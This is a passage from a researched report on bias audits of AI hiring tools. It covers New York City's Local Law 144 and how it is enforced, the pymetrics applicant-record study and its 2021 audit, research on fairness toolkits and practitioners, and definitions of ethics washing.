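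Auditors described some practices that broke the rules. They often guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, despite the ban on inferred data. One client had no records of sex and assumed that half of its applicants were women because about half of the US population is female. Some employers had another of their own departments conduct the audit and called it independent, although the rule excludes anyone who works for the employer.

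An auditor can break a rule without meaning to deceive. One who guesses race from names may be trying to include people the official method leaves out, and a careful guess could be more informative than a blank. An invented 50/50 split has no such justification because it adds no information about how the tool treated actual women.

Auditors also struggled to get data. Vendors often hold the records, but the law puts no duty on them, and some cited confidentiality agreements or feared revealing how their products worked. Some clients had never recorded race or sex "because it's sensitive", so they believed their tools could not be biased.

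One auditor objected to the requirement to compare every group with the one that has the highest rate. Analysts traditionally choose the groups they want to protect before looking at the data, but under this rule the results determine the comparison. The auditor thought this ruined the statistics and made cherry-picking easier. The first complaint is partly right, because chance often exaggerates the highest of several measured rates. But that makes disparities look larger, so a dishonest employer would usually prefer a fixed comparison group.

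### How the city checked compliance

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits government bodies, published an audit of the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit concluded that the system was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's department had reviewed 32 companies' bias audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential issues at the same companies.

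*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, which Timko and Schmidt wrote for DCI, reports that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. DCI sells these audits and produced some of those that Gerchick and colleagues criticized. The 17 issues did not necessarily involve 17 companies, and nobody has established that all of them were violations. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and could consult the city's technology office, but DLA Piper reports that it neither used the workbook nor consulted the office when deciding whether companies had complied.

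The department picked the 32 companies from lists that the ACLU and Cornell researchers had published, so all of them had posted an audit. The department could therefore find flaws in published audits, but not an employer that had wrongly declared itself exempt or withheld a bad result.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find such employers, and very few people complained. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a working hotline would have had limited effect, since rejected applicants can seldom tell whether software influenced the decision, let alone how much weight the employer gave it. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. But according to Timko and Schmidt,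 the Comptroller's staff found that the law does allow proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it.

In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited its limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints, check whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had identified, although it might look at some of them. It also declined to study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations without them, so it has little basis for saying that violations are uncommon.

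The department got a new commissioner in 2026, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Mayor Zohran Mamdani also expanded the department's budget and staff that year, and it has a new research and analytics division. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities, along with pricing, subscriptions and worker protections. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. More staff could improve the department's reviews, but the law they enforce sets no minimum impact ratio.

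### Weak rules or bad faith

Most of the problems in the published audits come from weak rules, and Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small subset to violations. An auditor can follow every rule and still produce a reassuring number by pooling records of other employers' applicants, applying a cutoff that nobody uses, and counting only the minority of people who disclosed their race. Even the random scores do not prove that the auditor meant to deceive. The researchers worked from public documents, so the auditor had evidently disclosed how it made the data, and the rules set no standard that the data failed to meet. The auditor may have been careless, or may have given a client without usable records the cheapest document that the law seemed to accept.

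Industry lobbying helped shape these weak rules. Groves and colleagues analysed 46 public comments on a draft and found that vendors had pushed for narrower definitions and more control over the audits. Civil society groups asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" condition, warning that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and the city did. Companies that later used the exemption did not have to manipulate any numbers. Vendors argued that the law was onerous, and they may have sincerely thought a broad rule impractical. The comments do not show whether any of them wanted to hide a biased product.

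Bad faith is more likely among the audits that the public cannot see. An employer that wants to hide a disparity has little reason to falsify a report, since it can decide that its tool is exempt or simply not publish. The removed audit, the clients who paid for audits and withheld them, and the low ratios in many published audits all fit this pattern. Some employers were willing to disclose low ratios, perhaps because they took the law seriously or did not expect to be sued. No one can tell how common withholding is, because no one has a list of the employers that use these tools or of the audits they have commissioned.

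It is also unclear whether the law has changed who gets hired. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. That choice changes how it treats applicants, which a better number in a report does not do by itself. Whether those applicants are better off depends on the people who now read their applications, and the law does not require anyone to audit those people's decisions.

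## What applicant records from deployed hiring tools show

A published bias audit gives only totals, so recalculating it for each job requires the underlying records. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed four years of records from pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants for large employers. They found that software can satisfy the four-fifths rule overall and still fail it for Black and Asian applicants in particular jobs.

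### Where the records came from

The records run from December 2018 to December 2022. They cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. pymetrics provided them voluntarily. Under the data agreement, the company could review the paper for 30 days before publication and have confidential information removed, but it could not veto the findings.

pymetrics does not screen résumés. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as altruism, processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics collects game results from at least 50 current employees in the job and trains a model to distinguish them from random people in its database. The model then scores each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5, about 58% of applicants for the average position. Employers make the final decision. But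 the average position attracts 2,404 applications, so Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection.

The models do not use race as an input, but 40% of applicants reported theirs, and the study compares outcomes among them.

### How pooling hides a disparity

Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published aggregate results that also raised no concern.

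When an employer uses the software for two or more jobs, the pooled ratio can look good even if every job has a large disparity.

| | White applicants advanced | Black applicants advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Job B | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Both jobs | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

The software disadvantages Black applicants for job A and white applicants for job B, so the disparities cancel out in the combined ratio. This doesn't help a Black applicant whom the software rejected for job A. If job A is in finance and job B is in a warehouse, the perfect ratio also hides that the software is sorting people into different kinds of work by race.

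Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary, explains the pymetrics result with a similar example about warehouse and finance jobs. Co-author Sarah Bana told Smith (2026), in an interview titled *Q&A*, that this was "roughly the pattern we found". But only 4 of the 877 positions had a disparity against white applicants that met the study's criteria. Smaller gaps in favour of Black applicants may have cancelled some of the disparity against them, but dilution probably hid more of it. A minority of jobs had large gaps, and pooling averaged them with many jobs that had small ones, just as other employers' records raised the ratio in the New York example from 0.5 to 0.94.

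Pooling can also create a disparity that no single job has. Suppose 80% of applicants advance at one job and 20% at another, regardless of race. If 80 of 100 white applicants apply to the first job, 80 of 100 Black applicants apply to the second, and the rest of each group apply to the other job, 68 white applicants and 32 Black applicants advance. The pooled ratio of Black to white selection rates is 0.47, although the ratio within each job is 1. Pooling therefore doesn't always make a vendor's results look better.

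Federal guidelines assess adverse impact job by job and were written with a single employer in mind. Bommasani and colleagues call a vendor-wide ratio an "improper, or at minimum an incomplete" way to apply them. They also note that New York City's guidance, which permits pooling, does not distinguish between overall ratios and ratios for each position.

### The disparities job by job

Bommasani and colleagues flagged a position if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. Because they tested hundreds of positions, they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the flagged positions on average.

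| Group | Positions tested | Flagged before correction | Flagged after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to flagged positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Chance probably doesn't explain the results for Black applicants. The data included slightly fewer Hispanic than Black applicants, so random variation should have affected both groups' results about as much, but the study flagged only six positions for Hispanic applicants.

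The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions tested, not of all 1,746. Nobody knows how many of the others would have failed with more complete data. Of the applications from Black applicants, 26% went to positions where the software discriminated against their group, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. In its summary, Stanford HAI incorrectly describes the 26% as a share of applicants.

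Neither figure is the share of people who lost an opportunity because of the disparity, because the software recommended many of the Black applicants to flagged positions. If it had recommended them at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have advanced, which is 29% of their applications to flagged positions and 7.5% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 applications.

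Grouping the positions by occupation did not reveal most of these disparities. In computer and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants narrowly passed at 0.81, but 8 of the 48 positions tested failed. Architecture and engineering was the only occupation whose overall ratio fell below 0.8, and it did so for both Black and Asian applicants.

The study also compared combinations of race and sex. Positions flagged for Black women received 44% of Black women's applications, and those flagged for Black men received 35% of Black men's. These figures are higher partly because the study compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's, which tends to rise when people are divided into more groups. When comparing by sex alone, the study flagged 17 positions for women and one for men.

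Many of these jobs may not be covered by US law. Only about a third of the applicants who gave a country were in the United States, and the most common city was London. Bana told Smith that some positions in the earlier research were overseas and may not have been subject to US employment law, but the same objection applies to her own study. The disparities still affect applicants, whichever country's law applies.

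### Applicants rejected everywhere

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation for any of them, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the average in the data, these rates would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The 4% figure comes from only 522 people, about 20 of whom the software always rejected. Most applicants (84%) applied only once.

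Part of the explanation is that pymetrics stores applicants' game results and reuses them for any application within 330 days. Different employers also shared 42 of the models, so someone who applied to two employers with the same model could receive exactly the same score from both.

But some people may have suited few of the jobs they applied for. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability, and acknowledge that this limits the finding. They compared their results with an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the rate at which applicants were rejected everywhere they applied was close to what independent decisions would produce. However, the economists had designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ more, so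 some would be rejected repeatedly even if employers made their decisions independently.

The researchers also had pymetrics score 939 randomly chosen applicants with 495 models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 models. In a simulation where people applied more widely but still to related jobs, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

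A bias audit would not detect whether the software repeatedly rejects the same applicants. If the software rejected the same 10% of every racial group at every employer, each employer could report an impact ratio of 1.

### The 2021 audit of pymetrics

pymetrics had already passed an outside audit. Computer scientists at Northeastern University examined its software in the summer of 2020. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, published the results in 2021.

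pymetrics paid for the work through a grant to the university. It paid in full before receiving the findings, so it could not make payment depend on a good result. The auditors kept the right to publish, after giving the company 30 days to fix any problems, and Wilson, in *Algorithm Audits*, has posted the contract and budget online. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the 2021 paper, but it states that they did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results.

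The auditors read the source code and confirmed that it applied the four-fifths rule correctly to two sexes and five racial and ethnic groups. The models did not use race or sex as inputs. The auditors then tried to get a biased model through the tests by manipulating employee data, as a dishonest client might. Each time, the software either removed the bias or failed to produce a model that passed.

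The auditors found that the software let a pymetrics data scientist upload a model without running the bias test. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection. They also found that game data was missing more often for some racial groups than for others, but the company's method of filling the gaps made no substantive difference to the test results.

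Wilson, Mislove and colleagues concluded in their report to the company, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, that pymetrics had passed, subject to stated limitations. They had agreed beforehand not to question the company's choice of metric or groups, and not to test combinations of groups, such as Black women. They did not investigate whether the company's games predict job performance, or audit the checks that pymetrics said it ran on models already in use.

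This last omission helps explain how the software could pass in 2020 but show disparities in the later study. Before deployment, pymetrics tested each model on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 people who had already played its games, with equal proportions from each protected group. The people who apply for a particular job may play the games differently. If 50% of white players and 45% of Black players in the bias group pass, the ratio is 0.9. If only 38% of the job's Black applicants pass, while the white rate stays at 50%, the ratio among applicants is 0.76.

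Wilson and colleagues recognized that the bias group might not be representative, but they considered the later checks a reasonable safeguard because pymetrics said it withdrew and replaced any model that failed them. If pymetrics did test each model on the people who applied through it, it should have noticed many of the 82 positions flagged for Black applicants, at least once enough people had applied. The auditors' report nevertheless states that the company's process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule". That was true of the test data they examined, but an employer could easily read it as describing its own applicants.

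### Were the decisions justified, and did anyone mean to mislead?

The applicant records are better evidence than most published audits because they contain the software's actual recommendations and the job each person applied for. But they do not include how well people performed once hired, which would bear on a business necessity defence. Bommasani and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the models chose good employees, or whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well. They also did not know whom employers interviewed or hired.

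The study cannot establish whether the software made hiring more or less fair than it would have been without it. Stanford HAI wrote in its summary that the tools "increase racial bias", but Bana told Smith that the paper contains no causal evidence. She suspects that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race, and that training models on a company's current workforce contributes to the problem.

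The evidence about motive is mixed. A vendor has a commercial reason to prefer a reassuring overall figure, and pymetrics (2023) claimed in a white paper that it proactively removed bias from each of its algorithms. But a company trying to conceal disparities would be unlikely to give outsiders millions of records without keeping a veto over what they published. pymetrics may have believed that its tests before deployment were sufficient, or that an overall figure was the natural way to describe its product. To show that it meant to mislead, someone would need evidence such as an internal message showing that staff knew of the failures in particular jobs and chose to publish the overall figure instead.

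Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to *Fortune*'s request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*). The study does not name the 156 employers, so the public cannot ask any of them to explain a particular result.

Employers may have been misled too. Bana told Smith that buyers tend to take an audit at face value. The bank Standard Chartered has posted *Understanding Your Assessment*, pymetrics' summary of its annual New York audit, which says the audit "ensures that our hiring tools are legally compliant". The audit can't ensure compliance with the separate laws against discrimination.

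An employer that relies on such assurances also takes a legal risk. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports Bana's view that the hiring firm bears the legal exposure, not the vendor. The vendor may be exposed too, since Dunham also reports that the judge in a case against the software company Workday has ruled that federal discrimination law can treat a vendor as an employer. Bana advises employers to check whom their software rejects for each job, and ideally to let a random sample of applicants past the screening stage to see how they fare. The employer could then compare people the software recommended with people it would have rejected, which would provide some of the evidence missing from the pymetrics records.

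## Reviews of ethics toolkits and interviews with the people who use them

The pymetrics records show which applicants the software recommended, but not why anyone chose to publish an overall ratio instead of one for each job. Researchers have studied why people make such choices by reading the instructions that come with ethics tools and interviewing people who build AI systems. They heard far more about lack of time, training and authority than about attempts to deceive, though people are less likely to admit to deception.

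### What the toolkits ask of their users

Wong, Madaio and Merrill, in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, examined whom toolkit designers expect to do ethical work and what help the toolkits provide. In May and June 2021 the researchers searched Google, as a practitioner might, and followed up references in recent papers. They found 57 candidate toolkits, excluded 30 (including some with little sign of use and some meant for classrooms), and analysed the documentation of the other 27. Technology companies had produced 16 of those 27.

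Many of the toolkits advise users to involve the people a system affects, but few explain how to find those people or give them influence over the design. Most of the practical help, such as code that calculates metrics, is for engineers. A developer who follows the instructions can therefore calculate a metric easily, but has to work out alone how to consult the people affected.

Some of the documentation also overstates what the tools can show. One toolkit's report rates a model as fair if it passes all the fairness metrics, although no finite list of metrics can establish that a model is fair. IBM was more careful with AI Fairness 360, whose documentation warns that its metrics do not capture the full scope of fairness.

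In a 2021 review, Ayling and Chapman found that nearly all AI ethics tools were for internal self-assessment and did not require teams to publish the results. A team that dislikes its first result can change the settings and run the tool again without anyone outside knowing.

Hollanek (2024), in *The Ethico-Politics of Design Toolkits*, drew on existing reviews to argue that most toolkits oversimplify ethics, which limits the change they can bring about. He contrasts them with alternatives based on feminist theory and critical design, including decks of cards for generating ideas. The creators of these alternatives do not separate ethics from politics. A fairness library can compare a hiring tool's error rates for men and women, while a discussion with the cards could lead a team to ask whether the employer should automate the decision at all. The discussion produces no score to manipulate,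 but it also gives outsiders little to check. Hollanek wants people to stop overselling toolkits, not to abandon them.

These criticisms concern the tools' text and design, so they cannot show what happens when someone uses one. Some of the tools have also improved. Fairlearn's maintainers, for example, added guidance on social science concepts after Wong and colleagues finished their analysis.

### How practitioners choose metrics and thresholds

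In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) gave 30 machine-learning practitioners a dataset and watched them investigate whether a model could predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Twenty had already used Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360. The other ten did the task without a toolkit, took a tutorial on one of the two, and then used that toolkit on a similar task about demand for medical services.

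Twelve of the 30 participants applied every metric in the toolkit without considering what each one meant, and declared the model satisfactory once certain metrics reached values they had often picked arbitrarily. Six of the ten newcomers did this, compared with two of the 11 most experienced participants.

The metrics conflict, so a practitioner who calculates them all without knowing what they mean has no basis for deciding which failures matter, and could easily settle on the metrics that pass. Calculating every metric can still look thorough, and publishing all the results would be useful to outsiders.

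How people had learned about fairness seemed to matter more than which toolkit they used. All ten participants who had discussed fairness with researchers or worked on it in interdisciplinary teams judged metrics by the situation in which the model would be used. Half of those who had learned about metrics mainly from the code looked at every metric without reflecting on what it meant. This doesn't prove that the discussions made the difference, because people who already think critically may be more likely to seek them out.

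Many practitioners never choose a fairness metric. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports interviews with 26 people who had experience of AI projects. Twelve reported little or no evaluation of fairness, and 11 used ordinary performance measures as a substitute. One participant, discussing a Covid-19 dataset, said that "if accuracy is greater than 80%, then the model is fair". By that standard, a model that is correct for 90% of men and 50% of women would be fair if men made up 80% of the data, because its overall accuracy would be 82%. A company could sincerely report that figure as evidence of fairness.

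The two studies recruited people differently, which may explain part of the contrast between them. Balayn and colleagues advertised in the toolkits' own online communities, among other places, and their volunteers typically wanted to learn more about the harms algorithms cause. Boufaied and colleagues left fairness out of their recruitment messages to avoid attracting people already interested in it. Their sample may therefore be closer to ordinary practice, but it included only 26 people. About 40% of the roughly 102 people who expressed interest later declined or stopped responding. The interviewers had to explain fairness to participants who did not know the term, which probably influenced some of the later answers.

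Specialists have trouble with these choices too. *I think this is fair* cites earlier research showing that AI experts often choose metrics that are easy to implement and common in legal or compliance work, such as demographic parity. In the paper's own study, people without AI expertise often wanted other metrics, such as counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision stay the same if the person's race or sex were different.

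For *Pragmatic Fairness* (2025), Smith, Madaio and colleagues interviewed 21 fairness experts from universities and companies, focusing mainly on recommender systems (software that suggests music, products or other items). Smith's dissertation, *Measuring the Immeasurable* (2025), quotes the interviews at length. One expert said that measuring fairness often means choosing arbitrary values with "no link to any real world value". Another feared that teams would try to improve a number without asking whether it reflected the main problem with their system. A third agreed that measurement loses something, but said that without defined metrics nobody could compare two systems or report on either.

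If even specialists consider many thresholds arbitrary, an arbitrary threshold in a published report is equally weak evidence of bad faith and of a fair system.

Tools can also influence how people define the problem. Balayn and colleagues cite earlier research in which practitioners inappropriately redefined their task to fit the available software. A lender that merged its credit tiers to suit a fairness library would be doing the same.

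### Who can act on an unwelcome result

Toolkit designers often assume that a person who notices a problem can get it fixed. The design company IDEO's AI Ethics Cards recommend that every team member feel empowered to raise a "Pause flag" if a feature seems wrong, but the cards cannot give employees the authority to delay a product. Wong and colleagues found only one toolkit, Design Ethically, with resources to help workers organize and gain some power over such decisions.

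Someone other than the person using the toolkit usually makes the final decision. Participants in the study by Balayn and colleagues often said that they could point out harms, but that whoever had requested the model would decide whether to deploy it. Smith, drawing on research with practitioners at Spotify, describes a division of labour in which fairness experts define the goals, evaluators measure them, and product managers make the final decisions and take responsibility for the outcome. A manager can have good reasons for releasing a system with a known disparity, such as evidence that the old one was worse. But if the company publishes only the manager's conclusion, outsiders can't tell whether the evaluators agreed.

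Responsibility is often unclear inside the company as well. Few of the participants in Balayn and colleagues' study could say clearly who was responsible where they worked. Some said developers should be, because their bosses can't read the code. Others said it should be managers, or the people who had commissioned the model. One worked for an organisation with an ethics committee and valued having decisions made collectively.

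Ali and colleagues described similar obstacles in 2023 after interviewing technology workers responsible for ethics. According to Smith's summary of this and related research, companies reward work using metrics tied to business goals, and product teams change often. An employee who delays a launch to investigate a disparity may therefore have no results to cite in a performance review. The experts interviewed later for *Pragmatic Fairness* said they were constrained by competing interests, a lack of power or access, and the need to win colleagues' support.

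Smith and colleagues argue that these constraints lead to "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's term for seeking a satisfactory outcome instead of an ideal one. An evaluator who lacks data on disability, for example, might compare only men and women. Smith defends such compromises, arguing that imperfect work on fairness is better than none.

The defence is reasonable if the evaluator reports what the compromise left out. Without that disclosure, satisficing can produce the same published result as fairness hacking. Suppose an evaluator tries one metric, hears from a manager that the result will alarm the client, tries another, and stops at the first one everybody can accept. The evaluator may not have meant to mislead anyone, but the company will still publish a favourable metric that the evaluator chose after seeing the results.

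Fixing a disparity can also look worse to the public than leaving it alone. Some methods of reducing bias change a model's predictions for certain people after it has made them. One participant told Balayn and colleagues that a company would find it hard to admit to this, asking "how would society react to it?" That worry gives a company a reason to choose a more flattering metric, which requires no such admission, over a change that might help the people affected.

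Interviews are a poor way to find out how often companies give in to such temptations, because people are describing their own conduct, usually from memory, and have reason to protect their employers. Some researchers also deliberately avoid the most revealing questions. In one study of a data ethics tool, the interviewers did not ask about the details of particular projects because organisations worry about their reputations. The New York auditors who spoke of withheld audits may have found it easier to be frank because they were describing their clients' conduct rather than their own.

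### Whether using a tool changes the product

The study by Balayn and colleagues provides some evidence that a toolkit can change how people work. In the first task, without a toolkit, the ten newcomers did not think to examine the fairness of the model's outputs. After the tutorial, they discussed unfair outputs, compared fairness metrics with accuracy, and began to consider how to reduce the disparities. One said the toolkit "made me realize that it's not only about the dataset". More experienced users said that toolkits saved them time and helped them explain fairness to colleagues who could not program.

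But between the two tasks, the newcomers had also taken a tutorial on fairness and spent part of a session lasting an hour or more answering questions about it. Several said that the conversation had affected them more than the software. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed another group that had the same conversation but no toolkit. The toolkits had no noticeable effect on whether participants considered other kinds of harm or questioned whether the hospital should use a model for this purpose at all. The study ended with an exercise, so it could not show whether any patient would have received different treatment.

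In *Brokering Ethics*, Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl (2025) studied the Data Ethics Canvas, a tool that organisations had used on real projects. The Canvas is a single page of questions about a project's data, the people it affects, its possible harms and how to reduce them. Teams typically discuss the questions in a workshop. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, publishes the Canvas and recorded 3,525 downloads in 2024. Between January and April 2025, the researchers interviewed 22 people who had used the Canvas or helped others to use it.

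Two participants said that the Canvas had stopped projects by showing that they were too risky. Stopping a project affects people far more than improving its score does, and it counters the common criticism that such tools never prompt anyone to ask whether a project should go ahead. Another five said the Canvas had allowed projects to proceed by helping teams see how to deal with their concerns. The interviews do not establish whether those teams made the projects safer or merely felt reassured.

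One participant used the Canvas in a workshop to persuade senior staff that ethics deserved more attention. The organisation then introduced mandatory ethics activities, with strict requirements to act on any concerns raised. These requirements are more likely to lead to lasting change than a single workshop, because they do not rely on one enthusiastic employee to follow up.

In other organisations, the people who ran the workshops often did not know whether anyone had acted on the results. Several participants thought one to three hours was too short for a proper assessment, let alone a plan. One said that the Canvas identifies a possible harm but "doesn't link to the enforcement work". Nearly all the workshops included only people from inside the organisation, so the people affected by a project could seldom point out what the team had missed.

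Users also skipped questions they considered irrelevant. One team that worked mostly with environmental data ignored the questions about personal privacy, which seems sensible. But a team could skip an awkward question in the same way, and the completed page might not show why.

The sample is probably biased towards the Canvas. Most participants were champions of the tool in their organisations, seven worked for the Open Data Institute, and two of the three researchers worked there part-time. Worth and colleagues disclose this and note that participants may have held back some criticism. They also found that participants had not formally evaluated how much change the tool had led to. The two cancelled projects are therefore credible examples of what can happen when organisations use the Canvas, but nobody knows how often such cancellations happen, or whether the organisations would have cancelled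 those projects anyway.

Such evaluations are rare for other tools as well. For *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) narrowed a list of 243 tools to 145, then selected 27 that covered a wide range of types and creators. They read 37 publications that discussed evaluations of those tools. Most of the evaluations examined whether people found a tool easy to use. Only four publications directly discussed effectiveness, which Berman and colleagues define as a causal relationship between using a tool and its intended outcome. Two of the four looked at the "initial effectiveness" of workshop guides, one in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops.

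Ease of use can work against a tool's purpose. A tool meant to make developers stop and reflect may need to slow them down, because one that fits smoothly into their routine may not change it. One of the publications also warned that people may trust an easy tool too much.

The tests were often unlike real work. Participants typically used a tool alone, although teams develop most AI systems. Many worked with the same public datasets, including COMPAS, Adult and German credit. A developer who finds a disparity in such a test doesn't have to persuade a manager to delay a launch. Berman and colleagues therefore distinguish whether a tool can work under ideal conditions from whether it has an effect when an organisation uses it.

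The review covered only public documents, so companies may have better evidence that they have not published. The reviewers all worked for an industry research institution and knew how hard it is to get time and money for this kind of evaluation. Madaio also co-wrote *Seeing Like a Toolkit* and *Pragmatic Fairness*, so the three studies' similar emphasis on organisational obstacles is not entirely independent.

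Berman and colleagues suggest learning from education and medicine, where researchers compare people who receive an intervention with similar people who do not. For example, a company with 40 product teams could give a fairness toolkit to 20 of them, chosen at random, and compare the systems that the two groups release over the next year. The results would be harder to interpret if engineers moved between teams and took what they had learned with them, or if the toolkit changed during the trial.

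The choice of outcome measure would matter most. If the company compared the teams by the toolkit's own fairness score, the 20 teams with the toolkit could do better just by learning which settings raise the score. Before the trial began, someone outside the teams would need to choose a measure, such as the share of qualified women each hiring system rejects. They would then need to calculate it from the decisions applicants received.

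## Company conduct and the evidence of ethics washing

A team can use an ethics tool carefully while its company exaggerates the results in public. Critics often call this exaggeration ethics washing. To support the charge, they must show that the company's practice contradicts a public claim it made about ethics. Some definitions also require evidence that the company meant to mislead.

### Claim, conduct and intent

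The term "ethics washing" is modeled on "greenwashing", in which a company exaggerates its care for the environment. The earliest definitions cited in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) are from 2019, by the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Thomas Metzinger. In an article for *MIT Technology Review* that December, the journalist Karen Hao urged people to stop "AI ethics-washing" and act. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) described how the word "ethics" had come to be used to argue for deregulation and self-regulation; a company with an ethics board could argue that it did not need a regulator.

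Biddle and colleagues found that the academic definitions of ethics washing share a pattern in which an organisation signals a commitment to ethics but its behaviour or intentions fall short. The Carnegie Council, a non-profit concerned with ethics in international affairs, stresses intentions, defining ethics washing as feigning ethical consideration to improve how others see a person or organisation. A critic would usually need internal messages or a witness to prove that intent.

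Biddle and colleagues define ethics washing by a company's behaviour because outsiders can observe it. On their account, a company that behaves badly but never advertises its ethics is not ethics washing. Critics do not have to settle which moral theory is correct, because they judge the company by its own claims. Biddle and colleagues do not specify how large the gap between claim and conduct must be, but suggest considering its size and consequences. A small gap may be only exaggeration, while a false claim about bias testing could contribute to a wrongful arrest.

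Under this definition, a company can be guilty of ethics washing while believing everything it published. This is a drawback because many readers will take "washing" as an accusation of dishonesty. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, avoids the problem by summarizing the literature as applying the label where ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". A critic can look for a constraint without knowing what anyone at the company believed, by asking whether the commitment ever stopped the company from doing something it wanted to do.

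### When an ethics office has power

Some companies advertise an ethics office that has no influence on their products. Biddle and colleagues call such an office merely symbolic, however thoughtful its members are. They argue that an office avoids this description if and only if it has power, meaning that it can get other parts of the organisation to do things they would not otherwise do. Using a theory of organisations from 1971, they set three conditions:

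- The office copes with uncertainty on the company's behalf, for example by influencing whether to release a product whose effects are hard to predict.
- The company cannot easily replace the office, because its members combine expertise in ethics and AI that is not available elsewhere.
- The office is central. Its work connects with that of other units, and the company's main operations would quickly suffer if it stopped.

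Their example is a council that Google announced on March 26, 2019, to advise on difficult questions under its AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness. The members were unpaid outsiders who would have met four times a year, and Google's engineers could have ignored their recommendations. Google dissolved the council nine days later, after people inside and outside the company objected to its membership.

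Biddle and colleagues conclude that the council was not central and did not appear to be coping with uncertainty. Closing it would not have disrupted Google's research even if it had operated for longer. But Google had promised only that the council would provide "diverse perspectives to inform our work", which it could do even if engineers were free to ignore its advice. The council closed before it could advise on anything, so nobody could observe whether engineers would have listened. The case is therefore good evidence that the council was weakly designed, but not that Google broke its promise. Dissolving the council dealt with the objections to its members, but not with the objection that such a body would have no power.

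The condition of centrality is flawed when applied to a watchdog office. Closing an office that regularly blocked harmful products would speed up the company's main operations. Biddle and colleagues note that several technology companies have eliminated their ethics offices without apparent disruption, and take this as evidence that the offices were not central. But a factory that dismissed its safety inspectors might also run smoothly for a while, whether or not the inspectors had been preventing accidents.

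A watchdog becomes central when someone makes it hard for a company to do without one. Biddle and colleagues describe three sources of this pressure: customers and the public, governments, and people the company depends on, such as major investors or hard-to-replace staff. For example, if a regulator required an ethics review before every release, a company that closed its ethics office would have to stop its releases.

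Giving an ethics office power does not guarantee good conduct either. Biddle and colleagues describe an office that is too small for the company it oversees, one that managers bypass when a deadline is close, and one that uses its power to cover up misconduct. Each office has some power, but the company could still be ethics washing.

They provide a list of questions for investigators. Two of the most useful are whether the office can refuse to approve a project and whether it has ever done so. They argue that a company that advertises its ethics has a duty to answer such questions, and that failure to answer is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to suspect ethics washing. It is riskier to treat thoughtful answers as evidence against ethics washing, because a company can pay someone to write them. A record of projects the office stopped would be more convincing than a description of its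 procedures.

### IntelliVision and "zero" bias

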